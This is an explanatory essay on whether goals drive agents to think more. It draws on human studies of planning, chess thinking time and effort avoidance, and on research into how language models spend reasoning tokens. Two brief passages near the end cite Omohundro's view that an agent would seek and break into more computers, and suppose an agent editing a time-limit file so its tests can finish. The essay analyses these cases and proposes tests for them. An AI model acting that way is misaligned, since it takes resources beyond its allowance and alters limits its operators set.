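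OpenAI does have evidence that AI helps with the work itself. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for running finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

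Researchers surveyed for the report also said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers come close to measuring what an upgrade is worth to its users, though nobody had to make the trade. The median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices, but this is weaker evidence of value because researchers may use more of something they don't pay for themselves.

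### Who decides to invest

In all this research, people decide whether to make the upgrade. An earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), says that people at OpenAI set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, a recent model. Those working on the first stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

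The upgrade condition therefore applies to the company. It pays the price, and its n and g depend on how many customers and research projects will use the better model and how much each will gain. The investment can be worthwhile even if the model that helps write the code doesn't want a better successor or anything else. High returns would mean that a capable agent with a suitable goal had more to gain from self-improvement, but they would not show that today's models have such a goal or would make the investment if they could.

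The company's reasons can also conflict. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down while METR was still collecting its data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own progress was speeding up and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A pause would have given it more time for safety work, but competitors might have used that time to catch up.

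## How people decide how long to think

A company can spend months working out whether better thinking is worth paying for, but someone deciding whether to think for another ten seconds can't. Lipman's regress suggests that a longer calculation might not settle the question anyway. Psychologists can still test whether people think more when they have more to gain from it, because people have goals and give up time and effort to think.

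### Resource-rational analysis

Rational models of the mind traditionally assumed that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility. In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people make systematic errors, which they attributed to heuristics, quick but fallible ways of reaching a judgement. According to *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020), psychologists have since proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation.

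Lieder and Griffiths suggest starting instead by asking which way of thinking would make the best use of a person's limited time and mental capacity, and using the answer to predict how people actually think. They adapted this standard from AI research such as Russell and Subramanian's work on finding the program that would do best on a given machine, and they treat the brain as the machine.

The researcher first states the problem that a person is trying to solve, such as finding a cheap route for a road trip. The next step is to list the mental operations available and what each one costs. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) treats these as elementary operations, each with a cost that reflects the mental resources it requires. The researcher then derives the best strategy h, which is the one with the highest value of

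E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ)].

Here u(result) is how much the person values the result of using h. The second term is the opportunity cost of using mental resources ρ for a time t. This version comes from *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023). It is the same trade-off that Hay and colleagues used for programs, but applied to a whole strategy.

Finally, the researcher compares the best strategy with what people do. If they differ, the researcher can revise the assumptions about people's mental operations or the time and effort they take, derive a new strategy and compare again.

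### Planning a route by clicking

*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) briefly surveys research that applies resource-rational analysis to choosing a strategy, controlling attention, planning and remembering. Callaway and colleagues (2022) treated planning as a sequential decision problem and ran experiments that made the individual steps of thinking visible. A person's final choice reveals little about those steps, because many different trains of thought could lead to the same choice.

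In the first experiment, 95 people each guided a cartoon spider along 25 three-move routes through a web. Each of the web's 16 locations held a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely, and participants earned a cent for every two points. The values were hidden at first, but participants could reveal one by clicking on its location and waiting three seconds. They had to start with the locations next to the spider and work outwards.

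A click stands for one computation, and the wait stands for the cost of that computation. Before the first click, every route has an expected value of zero. Half the time, a click on the first location of a route reveals a gain, which averages 7.5 points, and the participant can then take that route. Otherwise they can choose a different route, which is still worth zero on average. The first click is therefore worth 1/2 × 7.5 = 3.75 points before subtracting its cost. When Callaway and colleagues calculated the best strategy, they also found that planning isn't worthwhile if a click costs more than 3.75 points.

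Participants scored 4.94 points more per route than they would have by clicking at random, and 0.92 points less than the best strategy achieves with the same number of clicks. They usually chose sensible places to look. In 81.5% of clicks, they continued along a route at least as promising as any other. Random clicking does this 52% of the time, and the best strategy does it between 75% and 100% of the time, depending on the cost of a click.

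Participants were worse at deciding when to stop. The best strategy stops mainly when one route has a clear lead over the next best. They were more likely to stop as that lead grew, but the effect was only about a third as strong as for the best strategy.

A fixed habit of planning might do well in one layout by luck, so the second experiment, with 298 participants, used three. The large gains and losses were at the start of each route for one group, at the end for another, and anywhere along it for a third. When the large values were at the start, participants tended to compare the first locations of different routes. When they were at the end, participants tended to continue along the route they had begun, even if it started with a small loss. In the third experiment, another 291 people could click anywhere, and those who knew that the largest values were at the end tended to look there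 first.

Participants in that experiment were also biased towards planning forwards. When large values were equally likely everywhere, they worked forwards from the spider in 92.4% of their clicks, compared with 75.5% for the best strategy. They lost very little by this, because planning forwards worked almost as well. It may also be a sensible habit outside the laboratory, where people often have to imagine the first steps of a plan before they can tell where it might lead.

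The myopic rule, which values each click as if it were the last, generally scored poorly and didn't describe people's behavior well. So people seem to take into account what later thinking might add, even though they can't have calculated the best strategy, which has to cover more than four billion possible patterns of revealed values. They may learn from experience which computations are useful, as the program in *Learning to select computations* does, but researchers don't yet understand how people could learn this so quickly.

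These results support the view that a goal gives people a reason to think up to a point, and that they respond to that reason fairly well. But the problems were simple, participants had plenty of practice and immediate feedback, and everything they had found out stayed on the screen. People may do worse when they have to keep a complicated plan in their heads.

### Thinking time in online chess

Chess is much harder than guiding a spider, and its players have often practised for years. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied 12.49 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019 to find out whether players thought longer about positions where thinking would help more.

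They estimated this with Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than human grandmasters. To represent a choice made without much thought, they used the move Stockfish chose after looking only one move ahead. Then they let it look 15 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, and treated its judgement at that depth as correct. The benefit of computation is how much the deeper search improves the chance of winning. If the quick choice gives a player a 30% chance of winning and the better move gives 50%, the benefit is 0.2. If both searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero.

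Players took longer when the benefit was greater in all 11 of the site's standard time limits. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games.

A player can't know the benefit of thinking beforehand, so Russek and colleagues also estimated how much a player could expect to gain, given how good the moves looked at first and how wrong those first impressions were likely to be. This expected gain explained thinking times better than the actual gain did. Players tended to think for longer when several moves looked about equally good, even when the deeper search confirmed their first choice. They had good reason to check, because they couldn't know in advance that it would.

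Stronger players matched their thinking time somewhat more closely to the benefit of thinking. Even so, the correlation between time and benefit within a single game was usually only about 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time had other causes. Some of it may come from players misjudging when to think, and some from differences between the positions that are hard for a person and those that are hard for Stockfish.

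The researchers also measured the value of time by comparing the results of players who had equally good positions but different amounts of time left, and whose opponents weren't short of time. The harm that thinking longer did to a player's results grew faster than the time spent, and was greater for players who were already running low.

Suppose that using a fraction f of the remaining time lowers a player's chance of winning by f². With 100 seconds left, the player should be willing to spend up to 20 seconds to raise the chance of winning by 0.04, and up to 40 seconds to raise it by 0.16. A benefit four times as large justifies only twice as much time. With 50 seconds left, the limits are 10 and 20 seconds.

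Actual thinking times followed the same general pattern, rising with the benefit, but by less and less, and were longer in games with more time. Russek and colleagues did not use thinking times to measure the cost, which makes the agreement more impressive. But they had to choose a scaling factor for how long a computation takes a person, so the comparison tests the shape of the pattern, not the exact number of seconds. People tend to respond more slowly when they have more options or a harder choice, and this alone could make thinking time level off as the benefit grows. But it wouldn't explain why players thought longer in games with more time.

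Within a game, players followed the calculated strategy less closely. The strategy speeds up steadily as the clock runs down, whereas players moved fastest at the beginning and end and slowest in between. They also thought for longer in slower games, even when the position, the benefit of thinking and the time left were the same. They may be relying on a usual pace for each type of game instead of reassessing the value of each second. An economist who analyzed millions of Lichess moves similarly concluded that players adjust their attention less than a fully rational player would.

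Thinking can also have benefits after the game. *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*, by Schut, Russek and colleagues, links longer thinking to greater learning. If the extra thinking causes the learning, a long think that looks wasteful in one game could be worthwhile over a career. The chess measure leaves this benefit out because it counts only the improvement in the current move.

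### Avoiding mental effort

A chess player who thinks too long can lose on time. People also avoid mental effort when there is no time limit. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, ran six experiments in which people chose freely between more and less demanding courses of action.

*Is it cognitive effort you measure?* describes a task used to show that people prefer the less demanding of two options. In both options, participants see digits and judge either whether each is odd or even or how large it is. One option switches between these questions more often and so takes more effort. The experimenter doesn't tell participants about the difference or pay them for choosing either option.

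Later studies have found the same preference. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. Those with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more, so the preference doesn't seem to come from a lack of ability. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, 46 of 50 participants chose the easier of two tasks more often. The most recent study, *Switching Between Cognitive Control States? No, Thank You* (Ileri-Tayar, Bugg and Kool, 2026), is about switching between ways of controlling one's own thinking.

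This preference may be partly sensible. Participants in the larger study made mistakes on 7% of the harder trials and 5% of the easier ones, so someone who wanted to answer correctly had a small reason to choose the easier option. But Kool and Botvinick (2014) interpret the wider evidence as showing that controlling one's thoughts is something people inherently prefer to avoid, and that they do it reliably only when they have an incentive.

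If mental effort is unpleasant, people have a reason to think less besides saving time. Someone with a free afternoon and a difficult decision might then stop thinking well before the afternoon runs out. This is evidence against a general human drive to think as much as possible, but we can infer little from it about machines, which may have nothing comparable to mental effort.

People put in more effort when it is worth more to them. In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, people choosing a film to watch put in very little effort when all the films were highly attractive, and more when most were less appealing and finding the best one mattered. How easily they could tell the films apart seemed to affect their effort less than how much they had to gain.

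Not everyone avoids effort. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* adjusted tasks to each person's skill. When the two levels of difficulty were fairly close, participants as a group were nearly indifferent between them, though some preferred the harder level and others the easier one. *Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making* accordingly models two kinds of people, those who conserve effort and those who look for a challenge.

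Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht (2022) point out in *Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing* that the typical experiment offers a choice between a harder task and an easier one. A preference for the easier task doesn't show that people would rather do nothing than think. This is another example of Sharadin's point about comparisons.

Clay and colleagues reported in 2022 that rewarding people for mental effort can lead them to choose harder tasks later. If they still choose harder tasks when the effort no longer brings a reward, they may have come to value effort for its own sake. A person could therefore acquire a drive to think more than their other goals justify. This fits the argument that such a drive depends on an agent's history as well as its goals, though a small change in which tasks people choose is much weaker than a drive to think without limit.

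### Whether any behaviour can look optimal

Critics can object that researchers can make almost any amount of thinking look rational if they choose its cost, c, after seeing how much people think. In the A-or-B example, running no simulations is optimal if c is above 0.083, running one and stopping is optimal if c is between 0.0125 and 0.083, and running hundreds is optimal if c is small enough.

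Researchers have even more freedom if they can add new mental limitations. For example, Callaway and colleagues found that people preferred to plan forwards, so they added a forward bias to their model, which then predicted behaviour much better. But an extra assumption chosen to fit a discrepancy will usually reduce it.

One answer is to use the same cost to predict behaviour in a new problem. Suppose someone runs one simulation in A-or-B, so that c appears to be between 0.0125 and 0.083. If both options become worth ten times as much, c is a tenth as large relative to the stakes, and the person should run at least two simulations. If they still run one, either they aren't following the best strategy or the cost of a simulation has changed. The researcher needs independent evidence to claim that the cost has changed.

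Callaway and colleagues estimated their model's cost parameter separately for each participant, then tested how well the model predicted clicks on routes they had left out of the estimate. The model assumes that people follow the best strategy but sometimes make errors. They compared it with 48 combinations of familiar heuristics, many of which had more adjustable parameters. The model predicted clicks better than the heuristics did in seven of the eight layouts across the four experiments.

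In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested the model on a new task. The 93 participants acted as travel agents, planning a trip between two cities and typing in the names of cities along the way to see what the hotels charged. The model again made the best predictions when it included the forward bias, but without it a simpler heuristic did better. Participants departed from planning forwards in 7.2% of their searches, and were more likely to do so when it was more useful. So the bias carried over to a new problem, as we'd expect if it's a real feature of human planning. But the researchers re-estimated the cost of a search for this task, so they didn't test whether a cost measured in one task predicts behaviour in another.

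The other answer is to measure the cost separately, as Russek and colleagues did with the chess clock. They note that most earlier research assumed a cost instead of measuring it. With a measured cost, the results could have contradicted the theory in a way they can't when the cost is fitted. If players had spent more time on a move when time was more valuable to them, no choice of c could have hidden that. Measuring the cost also revealed the mismatch within games, which a researcher who could adjust the cost for each stage of a game might never have noticed.

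Even a successful prediction doesn't prove that people think optimally. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, accepts the method but objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes go from using optimal strategies as a research tool to claiming that people are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths had themselves written that people's heuristics shouldn't be expected to be perfectly resource-rational. Colombo (2020) also finds the method convincing, but doubts that it sets the standard for how people ought to reason.

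Mental effort remains the hardest case to measure. Game results show how much a second on a chess clock is worth, but there is no equivalent record of how burdensome a person finds a difficult sum. If a researcher infers a heavy burden from the person's refusal to do the sum, that burden can't then explain the refusal. The researcher could still use it to predict how much the person would have to be paid to do two such sums.

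## How AI models spend computation when they can think longer

Researchers can set the penalty an AI model faces for thinking and count how much thinking it does, whereas psychologists have to infer how burdensome a person finds a difficult sum. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If someone asks it how many minutes there are between 9:40 and 11:15, it might write that 10:40 is 60 minutes later and 11:15 another 35, and then answer 95. It produces this text one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the earlier ones, so the model can use the 60 when it works out the total. Each token also takes another round of computation, so the length of the reasoning is a rough measure of test-time computation, which is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question.

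Long reasoning can make a model seem to have a drive to think, an impression that conflates three possibilities. Training a model to succeed may lengthen its reasoning. The model may use its computation where it is most useful. It may also try to get more time or computing power without being told to.

### Longer reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case of reasoning that grew longer during training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek-AI took a model it had trained only to continue text and applied reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful kind more likely. The questions came from subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a program could check the answers. Training rewarded the model for a correct final answer and, separately, for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format.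 Neither reward depended on the content or length of the reasoning.

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question, 16 in the case of R1-Zero. Suppose four are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other twelve get 0 (leaving out the format reward). The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. It reinforces a pointless detour in a correct attempt as much as the step that solved the problem.

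During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew steadily longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens per question, and included more checking and more alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The old limit had apparently prevented some useful thinking.

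DeepSeek-AI attributed the growth in its model's reasoning length to the model's own adaptation. If that is right, the growth is a good example of a goal producing more thought, since the company rewarded only success.

### A formula that favours long wrong answers

Some of the growth in response length may be a side effect of the training formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO divides each attempt's reward or penalty by the attempt's length. If two wrong attempts each have a penalty of 1, each token of a 100-token attempt gets a penalty of 0.01, while each token of a 1,000-token attempt gets only 0.001. Training therefore discourages the long wrong attempt less strongly. Among correct attempts, it favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets more encouragement.

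The formula thus pushes a model toward short correct answers and long wrong ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same bias and traced much of it to the wrong answers. With a related training method, a model trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on correct ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a long wrong answer as diluting its own penalty.

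Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with a second division that gives extra weight to questions a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the original formula and with the corrected one. The model's reasoning got longer under both formulas while its rewards were rising. After the rewards levelled off, the reasoning kept getting longer only under the original formula. The corrected formula also made wrong answers much shorter on standard mathematics tests, without lowering accuracy.

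The researchers didn't retrain R1-Zero, which is hundreds of times larger, so nobody can tell from this experiment how much of its growth came from the bias. They also found the bias in five popular open-source programs for another training method, even though that method's published formula doesn't include the division.

### How much the goal explains

Even with the corrected formula, training for success lengthened reasoning until about the point where longer reasoning stopped bringing more success. This is roughly what the value of computation would predict if c were zero, as it was here, because the reward included no penalty for tokens. Extra reasoning that neither helped nor harmed success therefore didn't change the reward, and in such cases the original formula pushed the model towards longer reasoning.

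It's less clear that any of the model's own goals caused this. DeepSeek's researchers wanted correct answers, and their training procedure selected whatever kind of text produced them. The model didn't have to know that longer reasoning would help, or want it to. Similarly, the program for A-or-B that always runs one simulation doesn't contain the reason it does so.

The researchers' prompt also told the model to reason before answering. R1-Zero's base model already wrote things like "wait" and went back to check its work when Liu and colleagues gave it 500 mathematics questions. It had probably picked up this habit from its original training text. Reinforcement learning made the habit more common, but the answers in which R1-Zero reflected on its work weren't necessarily more accurate.

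R1-Zero is evidence that rewarding success can produce longer thinking when longer thinking helps. It supports Omohundro's conclusion about what would be useful, but it is poor evidence for his explanation that the agent sees the benefit and acts to get it.

### An exam with a shared budget

DeepSeek-AI reported that R1, the model it developed after R1-Zero, used fewer tokens on simple problems and more on complex ones, though it still sometimes overthought the simple ones. Matching tokens to complexity is reasonable when each question is treated separately. When several questions share a token budget, the number to use on each also depends on what else those tokens could do, as it did for the agent with 100 decisions and 1,000 simulations.

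*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models spend a limited reasoning budget on mathematics exams. There were 50 exams each of 5, 10 and 20 questions, with the points for each question printed beside it. The prompt stated a budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam and told the model to maximize its score. The model could answer in any order, skip questions or come back to them. It reasoned in one continuous passage, which the researchers cut off at the limit, and then gave its answers separately. Two of the models were small ones derived from DeepSeek-R1, three were from the Qwen3 family, and two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

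A good strategy for an exam with a fixed token budget depends on points per token. Suppose the budget is 3,000 tokens, one question is worth 15 points and takes all 3,000, and six others are worth 10 points each and take 500 tokens each. A model that starts with the 15-point question gets 15 points, while one that skips it and answers the other six gets 60.

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared. The correlation between a question's place in the exam and when a model worked on it was 0.68, where 1 would mean strict order and 0 no relationship. The next table shows how the number of tokens a model spent on a question correlated with its position, difficulty and points, averaged over all seven models.

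| Tokens spent, compared with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Later questions got fewer tokens, especially in longer exams. Harder questions got more tokens, but the difference was smaller when the budget was tighter. The number of points a question was worth made almost no difference to how many tokens it got. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models used more tokens on hard questions because they kept going once they had started one, not because they had allocated more effort in advance.

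As a result, many questions got no attention. The five smaller models made a serious attempt at 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on an average of 4.5 questions in 10-question exams and 4.7 in 20-question exams.

The researchers also estimated which questions had been worth attempting. They gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, and recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. In one set of exams with 10 questions, the models' choices overlapped 59% with the questions offering the most points per token, the same as random selection would give. They overlapped 76% with the earliest questions. About a third of all tokens went to questions that the same model had failed to solve with the larger budget.

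No model could have known all this beforehand, and a single separate attempt is only a rough guide to how many tokens a question needs. But the points were in the prompt, so difficulty in predicting its own performance can't fully explain why a model ignored them. Part of the reason may be that the prompt ended with an instruction to think through each question carefully, even though the model should have skipped several.

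When the prompt told the models that questions differed in difficulty and that they should plan their token use, the five smaller models attempted 54% of the questions in the longest exams instead of 40%. They spread their tokens more evenly but did not give more weight to the points each question was worth.

In another test, the easiest questions were worth the most points. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still largely worked in the printed order, so they scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower when the hardest questions came first than when the easiest did. The smaller models' average scores changed by less than three percentage points, and some of these models departed from the printed order more.

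A simple alternative is to give each question an equal share of the tokens. Compared with this, models that divided the budget themselves did 2.6 percentage points better with five questions and 5 points worse with 20. Poor allocation may not explain the whole difference, because separate questions are also less distracting. A smaller experiment with computer code gave similar results. The models worked almost exactly in the printed order, and point values again had hardly any effect.

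These models could all solve hard mathematics problems, and allocating their computation better would have served their explicit goal. They still allocated it badly, as one would expect if thinking and deciding what to think about need separate training. However, more capable models were available and might do better.

### Training on the value of computation

If models don't learn this on their own, their developers can put the value of computation into the reward. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, introduced the first training reward of this kind for language models. For a question x with correct answer y, the reward for a piece of reasoning z is

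R = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ log(length of z).

P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer without the reasoning, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that it does so after writing the reasoning. The first two terms together are the benefit of the reasoning, and the last is a penalty for its length. The researchers choose γ, which sets how large that penalty is.

Suppose γ is 0.1 and the reasoning is 100 tokens long, so the penalty is 0.46. If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 90%, the benefit is 0.59 and the reward is 0.13. If it raises the probability only from 90% to 95%, the benefit is 0.05 and the reward is −0.41.

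For each training question, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning. The researchers kept the one with the highest reward among those that led to the correct answer, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. When all four failed, they showed the model the answer and let it try again.

Three small models, tested on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, wrote 20% to 27% fewer tokens after this training than after a similar method based only on whether answers were correct. They wrote about 36% fewer than when prompted with worked examples. Accuracy was about the same or slightly higher.

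A model could save that much by reasoning less on every question, so the researchers compared easy and hard questions. They counted a question as easy if Phi-2, one of the models, could answer it without reasoning. After the ordinary training, Mistral 7B, another of the models, used 98 tokens on easy questions and 149 on hard ones. After training on the value of computation, it used 32 on easy questions and 125 on hard ones. This cut its reasoning by two thirds on easy questions, where reasoning was least useful, and by only about a sixth on hard ones.

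The reward differs from the value of computation in two important ways. It measures improvement by the logarithm of a probability, so raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. The penalty for length is also logarithmic. Going from 10 tokens to 20 adds as much to it as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each further token adds less than the last. On a chess clock, by contrast, the harm from thinking longer grew faster than the time spent. De Sabbata and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty per token, but the logarithmic one worked better.

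The formula also leaves out the stakes, so a model trained this way would have no particular reason to think longer about a question on a medicine dose than about an equally difficult quiz question. Because the benefit depends on the correct answer, only the trainer can calculate it. The model learns a tendency to write more on the kinds of question where that helped during training.

### A separate controller

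It may also become clear partway through a question that a model has already reasoned enough. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reasoning model unchanged and trains a second, smaller model to supervise it. At the end of a paragraph, this controller reads the reasoning so far and lets the model continue, tells it to be brief or to skip unnecessary steps, or has it stop and answer.

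The controller receives a fixed reward when the final answer is correct and a penalty when it is wrong. Correct attempts also get a bonus for being short compared with other correct attempts at the same question. If three correct attempts took 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they would get the full bonus, half the bonus and no bonus, respectively.

This gives the controller much less reason to stop early with a wrong answer, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and the full bonus is 0.5. Stopping early with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 1. Continuing until the chance is 90%, with no bonus, is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The accuracy the controller will give up for speed depends on the size of the bonus, just as the best stopping point in A-or-B depends on c.

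The controller reduced output length by 53% and raised average accuracy by 4.7 percentage points over seven tests with the model it was trained on, a small one derived from DeepSeek-R1. It also worked with models it had never supervised. On Qwen3-14B, length fell by 50% and accuracy rose by 2.9 points. With a larger model in the DeepSeek family, average accuracy on four tests fell only from 62.3% to 62.1%, while the output was 46% shorter.

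Wen and colleagues also tried replacing their small trained controller with DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, a model more than a hundred times larger, and average accuracy was 7.6 points lower. General ability evidently doesn't make a model good at judging when another model should stop.

### An agent that reasons about what to do next

An agent that works on one problem for hours must decide what to do next as well as when to stop. If it has a promising proof with one doubtful step, for example, it can try to prove that step, have the rest checked, or start again. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that makes such decisions separately from the work. One part, the controller, reviews what the agent has found, lists possible next steps, judges which is worth spending the remaining budget on, and assigns the work to other parts. The researchers prompt the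 controller to weigh the options, much as a person would. It doesn't calculate the value of a computation.

They compared this agent with a simpler one that had the same underlying model and workers but chose each action in a single step, with access to the full history of its work. Each agent was limited to 100 calls to the model on reasoning problems and 1,200 on a test that involved reconstructing computer programs. Calls made by the controller counted toward these limits.

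The agent with the separate controller scored higher than the simpler agent in all 12 comparisons (three underlying models on four tests), by about four percentage points on average. With GPT-5.5, the gain was 7.8 points on the programming test (71.5% versus 63.7%) but only 0.4 points on a test of long chains of reasoning, which is too small to mean much.

Deliberating about what to do helped only when the budget was large enough. On the programming test with Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the deliberating agent scored 56.6% and the simpler agent scored 62.7%. With 1,200 calls, the deliberating agent scored slightly higher than the simpler one. On chess problems, the separate controller also seemed to do harm by reconsidering answers that were already correct.

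The comparison doesn't show which feature of the agent helped. The agent kept a short summary of its progress, while the simpler agent had to work from a history that could exceed a million characters, and this difference may have mattered as much as weighing the options. The two agents also had the same limit on calls but didn't make the same number, and some calls are much longer than others.

### Using an allowance and getting a bigger one

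Omohundro expects his chess robot to seek more computers, and to break into them if necessary. Using up an allowance is much more ordinary. In the exams with computer code, between 96% and 100% of the longest ones reached the token limit, and R1-Zero wrote more when its developers raised the maximum, but neither model could have got a larger allowance by asking for it or taking it.

Some agents leave much of their allowance unused. On the programming test, the simpler of Dahal and colleagues' two agents used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls with GPT-5.5, although its prompt included the number remaining. It had no use for the other calls after the task, so on Omohundro's view it should have kept working as long as there was some chance of improvement. The agent with the separate controller used most of its allowance and scored higher, so improvement was possible. But with Opus 4.8, the simpler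 agent doubled its calls and gained less than three points. It may sometimes have stopped because it couldn't think of anything useful to do, which is a failure of planning more than a lack of any wish to continue.

These experiments can't show whether a model would try to get more time or computing power on its own initiative. Even if one did, its behavior could have several explanations. Suppose an agent writing a program edits the file that sets a time limit just before its tests would exceed it. The agent may have worked out that it couldn't finish its task otherwise. But its operator may have told it not to stop until every test had passed, or its training may have rewarded similar edits, so that it now makes them without considering why.

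Investigators could separate these explanations by repeating the run and changing one thing at a time. If the agent edits the limit even when the tests will finish with time to spare, the edit is probably a habit. If it stops when they remove the operator's instruction, the instruction explains much of the behavior. An agent that wants the time for its task should leave the limit alone when the tests are fast, and make the program faster when that is easier than changing the limit.

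Passing this test would show only that an agent wanted more time for one task. The argument for self-improvement also predicts that agents will gather computing power they expect to be useful in later decisions.

### Telling a habit from a choice

Researchers can test whether a model reasons at length because the reasoning is worthwhile or out of habit by varying the points for a question and the penalty for each token. A model that reasons because it is worthwhile should write less when the penalty rises and more when the question is worth more points. It should also stop once further reasoning couldn't change its answer. Multiplying both the points and the penalty by ten should leave the length about the same, because only their ratio matters. A model that reasons at length out of habit would write the same amount throughout, or change how much it writes when the numbers get larger.

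Training can also produce a habit of responding to prices. A model trained with a charge for tokens might shorten its reasoning whenever it sees one. It would be more informative to test the model with a reason to hurry that it never encountered in training, such as a patient who gets worse as it thinks.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, ran an experiment close to this, in which a model could also pay for more powerful computation. The model saw a series of numbers from 1 to 16, each with a label of 0 or 1. Usually the label was 1 for every number above some threshold, apart from occasional random errors. Sometimes the real rule was more complicated, and the label was 1 only within a certain range. The model could pay to use a better method of prediction that allowed for such ranges. Leaving aside cheaper alternatives, this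 was worth doing if

gain per round × rounds left > price,

which is the condition for buying an upgrade. With a gain of 0.3 per round and 20 rounds left, a model should pay 4 but not 8.

The researchers trained some very small models on this task, rewarding them for accurate predictions and subtracting whatever they paid. The models learned to give the price nearly the right weight, scoring between 0.91 and 0.96 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means weighting it correctly. They responded equally well to the number of rounds left. This shows that training on net value can make models sensitive to price, at least within the range of prices they practised with.

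Ordinary language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did badly when they had to answer without reasoning. They made nearly the same decision whatever the evidence when the prompt gave only the series of numbers, the prices and the rounds left. Yet when the researchers asked them to predict labels, their predictions had often shifted towards the more complicated rule, so the evidence was affecting their predictions without informing their decisions. When the prompt also stated the gain per round, most of the models were more likely to pay for a larger gain, but the price still had almost no effect.

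When three models could reason first, they gave the price about the right weight, with scores of 0.85, 0.99 and 1.12, but they had to be told the gain from the better method. Only Qwen 3 8B finished its reasoning without that information, and it didn't work out the gain from the evidence.

The same model took the mathematics exams, where it gave little weight to points. The two results are compatible because an exam paper shows what each question is worth, but not how likely the model is to solve it or how many tokens that will take. The model would have had to estimate both itself.
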